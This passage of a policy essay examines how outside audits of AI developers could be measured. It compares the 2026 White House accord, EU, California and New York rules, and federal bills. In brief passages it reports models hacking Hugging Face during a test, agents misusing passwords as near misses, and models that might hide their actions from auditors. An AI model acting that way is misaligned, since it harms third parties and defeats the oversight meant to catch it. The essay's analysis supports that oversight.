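The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The researchers would need about 46 incidents before the audits and 23 after. The table shows how the answer changes with the number of incidents and the size of the effect.

| Reduction in incidents | Years on each side, starting from 3 incidents a year | Years on each side, starting from 30 incidents a year |
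|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 73 | 7 |
| 9% | About 620 | 62 |

Johnson and colleagues estimated that American workplace inspections reduced injuries by 9%. They could detect this effect because they had data on thousands of workplaces with many injuries. Audits of AI developers could be just as effective, but nobody could show it from serious incidents alone.

Even 15 years of data would not settle what effect audits have, because the models at the end would have little in common with those at the start, and far more people might be using them. Starting audits at different times in different companies, as Norway did with its hospitals, would help to separate the effect of audits from general trends, but it would not provide more incidents to study.

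Audits may also reveal more incidents. Suppose the six developers have six incidents a year but notice only three. If audits halve the true number and lead the companies to notice every case, the official count stays at three and the audits appear useless. This is a realistic concern, since Anthropic discovered one of its incidents while gathering material for METR.

### Near misses and process measures

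One substitute is to count near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, an AI agent might obtain a password it should not have but not use it. If there are ten near misses for every serious incident, researchers could detect a halving of the near-miss rate with about a year and a half of data on each side of the change.

Near misses help predict serious incidents only if the two have similar causes. Worker accidents at American nuclear plants had no clear relationship with the plants' safety culture scores, so a count of minor mishaps may be a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe. An AI agent's misuse of a password is probably a better indicator of a future loss of control than a customer's complaint about a wrong answer.

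The number of near misses reported also depends on how willing staff are to report them. To avoid this problem, auditors could draw random samples of logs from before and after the audits began and search both for near misses in the same way. Developers would have to start keeping suitable logs now, including on systems they consider unimportant. Even then, a newer model might be better at hiding what it does, which would lower the count even if near misses were no less common.

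Process measures are more practical because the data accumulate quickly. An auditor could record how often testers finished their work before the release decision, or how often employees who raised a concern got a substantive reply within two weeks. If the share of concerns that got such a reply rose from 60% to 80%, an auditor could detect the change with about 80 concerns from before the audits and 80 from after, at the same significance level and chance of detection. A large developer might receive that many concerns within months.

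A faster reply does not prove that anyone fixed the problem, so the auditor should also track a few concerns through to their outcome. Managers tend to concentrate on whatever the auditor counts, which may be why written handovers declined after Norway's sepsis inspections. Auditors could keep a long list of possible measures and choose a few at random each year, once the work being measured is finished.

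## The White House accord and legal requirements for outside audits

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement that calls for outside audits. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

### Four commitments and their dates

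Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any faults.
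3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

The fourth layer matters most for safety culture because it lets bad news bypass the managers responsible for the problem. A recent case at OpenAI shows why this could help. During a test in July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that the company had ignored cybersecurity concerns that staff raised months earlier. An auditor who tested OpenAI's controls might have found the technical weakness, but would have had to read internal messages or talk to staff to learn that someone had already warned about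 it.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The Jerusalem Post quotes the White House as saying the companies will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

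This sequence is awkward for the auditors because they may start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. The companies will write those standards themselves. The board committee could meet as soon as 31 days after the auditor signs a contract. METR's recent assessment at Anthropic took 11 weeks, so most committees will probably hold their first review without a finished outside audit.

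Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, but the later December statement describes an internal team and an external auditor who will "monitor model safety". A company could satisfy the December wording by paying for tests of its models without letting anyone examine how its staff run the controls.

### What the accord leaves out

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord also does not specify what auditors may see, what qualifications they need or whether their findings will be published. A company could comply by hiring an auditor on 31 December, handing over only a policy document and keeping the report private. Gujarat's discredited pollution audits were stricter on paper, because they had rules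 on auditors' qualifications and rotation.

The White House accord does not define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest, such as when an assessor has helped design the controls it is judging. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships and independent checks on the quality of assessors' work. Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and would gain customers from such rules, which is a reason to be careful about these proposals.

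Accrediting the assessors would help only up to a point, since an accredited company certified the Ali Enterprises factory. Quality reviewers would also need to repeat some of the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

Letting companies choose among assessors is risky even if every assessor is fairly strict. Suppose each one would pass 20% of unsound companies, the assessors judge independently, and a company can sound out several before hiring one. Then:

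chance that an unsound company finds a lenient assessor = 1 − (1 − 0.20)ᵏ

Here k is the number of assessors the company approaches. An unsound company that approaches five has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass, and a sound company that did the same would almost certainly get one. A pass from a single assigned assessor who approves 95% of sound companies would multiply the odds that a company is sound by 4.75. If the company could shop around among five assessors, a pass would multiply those odds by only about 1.5. These numbers are invented, and real assessors would often agree with each other, which would make shopping around less effective. But few assessors will know which rivals a company approached first.

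### The case for starting with voluntary steps

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the accord "is a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. The text allows for further steps, mentioning that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

One argument for delaying a law is that nobody yet knows exactly what it should require. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of proposals for federal rules, warns that third-party audits depend on methods that do not yet exist. A law that required the wrong method could be hard to correct. The Joint Commission took decades to discard hundreds of hospital requirements, and AI changes much faster than hospital care. Voluntary audits could show which methods work before legislators choose one.

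Another argument is that a company can set an example. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practice at one developer attracts recruits, and rivals copy it to avoid losing them. The events of this autumn fit that account fairly well. Anthropic promised outside evaluators lasting access in September, the accord followed within weeks, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. However, the companies were also reacting to a series of hacking incidents and the prospect of legislation, so Anthropic's example may have played only a small part.

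Developers can also reduce voluntary access when it becomes inconvenient. By early December, Apollo Research was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had warned Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

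If audit methods are immature, that is a good reason for flexible rules but a weaker reason for having no rules, because a legislature can require access, independence and publication without prescribing any particular test. A voluntary scheme also produces little evidence about methods unless someone publishes what the auditors did and found, and the accord has no provision for that. Nor does the accord cover companies that don't join, which may be the ones most in need of an audit.

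### What Europe, California and New York require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, those that could affect society on a large scale. A developer can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. Signing the code is optional, and Meta refused.

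Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests. These evaluators examine only the model, not the company. Signatories are exempt if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they have searched for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. The second exemption is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help new ones get started. As a guide, the code treats at least 20 working days as enough time for most evaluations.

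The code does deal with culture separately. It requires companies to promote a "healthy risk culture" and lists signs of one. For example, leaders explain the safety framework to staff, staff can challenge decisions about risk, and anonymous surveys find that people feel comfortable raising concerns. Staff also use the internal reporting channels, and someone acts on their reports.

The code is much more specific than Norway's rule for petroleum companies, which required a sound culture without defining it. Some of the signs it lists are more useful than others. Survey answers had only a modest relationship with performance at American nuclear plants, while reports and the responses to them leave records that an outsider can check, though the code does not require any outsider to check them. The Commission could ask to see them, since it oversees compliance with the AI Act and gained the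 power in August 2026 to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. But it will probably look first at matters that are easier to prove than a poor culture.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but they do not have to use any. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, which is very little for a frontier developer.

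SB 53's whistleblower rules may do more for safety culture than its provisions on third parties. Large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers, send monthly updates to anyone who reports one, and inform directors about the reports at least once a quarter. An auditor could use the resulting records to check how long a concern stayed open and whether directors heard about it, but no auditor currently has a right to see them. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

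New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it centres on a published framework. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires developers to hire an outside evaluator. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents regular independent evaluation as one way the company's proposal goes further than the two state laws.

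Both laws therefore resemble a requirement that companies keep their word. This is useful because a company can now be fined for exaggerating its safety practices. But regulators without auditors or inspectors will depend mostly on whistleblowers, journalists and the companies' own reports to learn of violations.

### Three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

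The oldest bill is the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July with requirements for independent audits and incident reports that depend on the developer's size. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. It contains no binding federal safety standards.

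*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) defends the July version, which would license private "independent verification organisations" to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes such organisations. Freedman and Hadfield point out that the public learned of the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them.

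Freedman and Hadfield also expect a market for verification to draw expertise out of the AI companies. Gujarat's market for auditors did not keep them honest, but insurance might make a market for AI verification different. An insurer that relied on a lenient verifier could lose money, so it would have a reason to insist on a strict one. However, insurers need loss data to set prices, and there is almost none so far on catastrophic AI accidents.

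Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also rely on independent verification organisations, but it would require developers to obtain a licence before releasing an advanced model. As with Britain's offshore safety cases, the burden would be on the developer, and the benefit might come less from refusals than from the improvements developers make to win approval. Licensing releases would not by itself protect against models that a company uses only internally.

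Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced it in November, and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. The act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. The models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

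Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in early 2027, the evaluators would arrive in the second half of 2028, by which time the companies will probably have replaced today's models several times. Passage is also doubtful. Trump opposes federal legislation, and the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

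### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's November essay also proposes a law that would put evaluators inside AI companies, with access like an employee's. This is one of five principles, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI that improves itself, and controls on the overall pace of development. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei conceded that even in safety reports hundreds of pages long "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". It is harder for a company to choose what evaluators learn when they can approach its staff directly.

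Anthropic has already given METR's staff access to the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes the access as permanent, though Anthropic granted it voluntarily and could withdraw it. Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would stay at a company whether or not it liked their findings, much like resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. The government could rotate its evaluators to keep them independent, but it may struggle to recruit people who understand frontier models because the companies can pay them far more.

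The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework under which developers would hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would keep developers from picking the most lenient one. Anthropic has been less demanding in some of its lobbying. Its confidential draft bill from October, covered in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the results.

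These two positions may be compatible if "financial ties" means ties other than the fee. But even with a flat fee, a developer could still drop a strict evaluator, as plants could in Gujarat. It therefore matters more whether the draft bill includes the assignment system than how it words the rule on fees.

Under the draft, evaluators who found certain kinds of imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks the draft could make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are today. Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies".

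The high threshold is poorly suited to problems of safety culture, because habits such as rushing tests or ignoring warnings rarely pose an imminent risk that anyone can quantify. An evaluator who noticed the equivalent of Davis-Besse's clogged filters at an AI developer could report it to the company, but the government could not block the model on that basis.

### The schemes side by side

A dash marks a point that published summaries of a proposal leave open.

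| Scheme | Who picks the assessor | Who pays | Access | How long | After a bad finding | Is culture assessed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Company | Company | Not set | Not set | Board committee should make sure the company fixes it | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Company | Not set | Enough to test the model properly | 20 working days or more, as a guide | Commission can demand changes or impose fines | Company must promote it, with no outside check required |
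| California's SB 53 | Company, if it wants one | Company | Not set | Not set | No set consequence, but fines for breaking its own framework | No, but staff can report dangers anonymously |
| New York's RAISE Act | Company, if it wants one | Company | Not set | Not set | As in California, with higher fines for repeat violations | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Probably the company, from licensed organisations | Probably the company | — | Repeated assessments | Government can block dangerous models | — |
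| MONITOR Act (bill) | — | — | — | Before each release | No approval to release | — |
| SAFE AI Act (draft bill) | Government | Presumably the government | Inside the company, before internal use or release | Continuing presence | Commerce Secretary can block the release | — |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Probably the company, from registered evaluators | Company may pay | — | Periodic | Report within 72 hours if the danger is imminent | — |
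| METR inside Anthropic, a voluntary step towards Amodei's proposed law | Company | METR, which takes no fee | Similar to an employee's | Open-ended | METR can publish, and the company decides what to do | Possible but not required |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the inspections that changed practice, because the government would choose the assessor and could act on a bad finding, as in American workplace inspections. The Act would still lack return visits, which seem to have helped in Norway's sepsis inspections, and repeated measurements, which seem to have helped in Gujarat, unless the final text adds them.

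The MONITOR Act shares the power to act, but its likely effect depends heavily on who chooses the verification organisation. If developers do, a strict licence could rest on evidence from a lenient verifier. The same is true of the FRONTIER Act, which has no binding standards to support a verifier that wants to withhold approval.

The accord most closely resembles the arrangements that mainly changed documents. Companies choose and pay the assessor, write the standards, and decide how to respond. A hospital or factory under those conditions could greatly improve its paperwork while changing little on the ward or factory floor. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are designed to rely on documents, and the penalty for untrue ones is modest.

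The EU code is harder to classify because its evaluators test only models, but a regulator with real powers backs them, and the code is the only scheme here that makes culture an explicit duty. METR, by contrast, has excellent access at Anthropic but no power to make the company act. Its work may still change practice, since its questions have already led Anthropic to correct its reports and uncover an incident.

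The accord's signatories could fix some of its weaknesses without waiting for Congress. At its January meeting, each board committee could publish the auditor's name, fee and scope, and list anything the company refused to show the auditor. Transluce has already secured a promise that it can disclose OpenAI's refusals. If the other companies allowed the same disclosure, customers and regulators could at least tell an auditor who had spent months with internal records from one who had read only a policy document.
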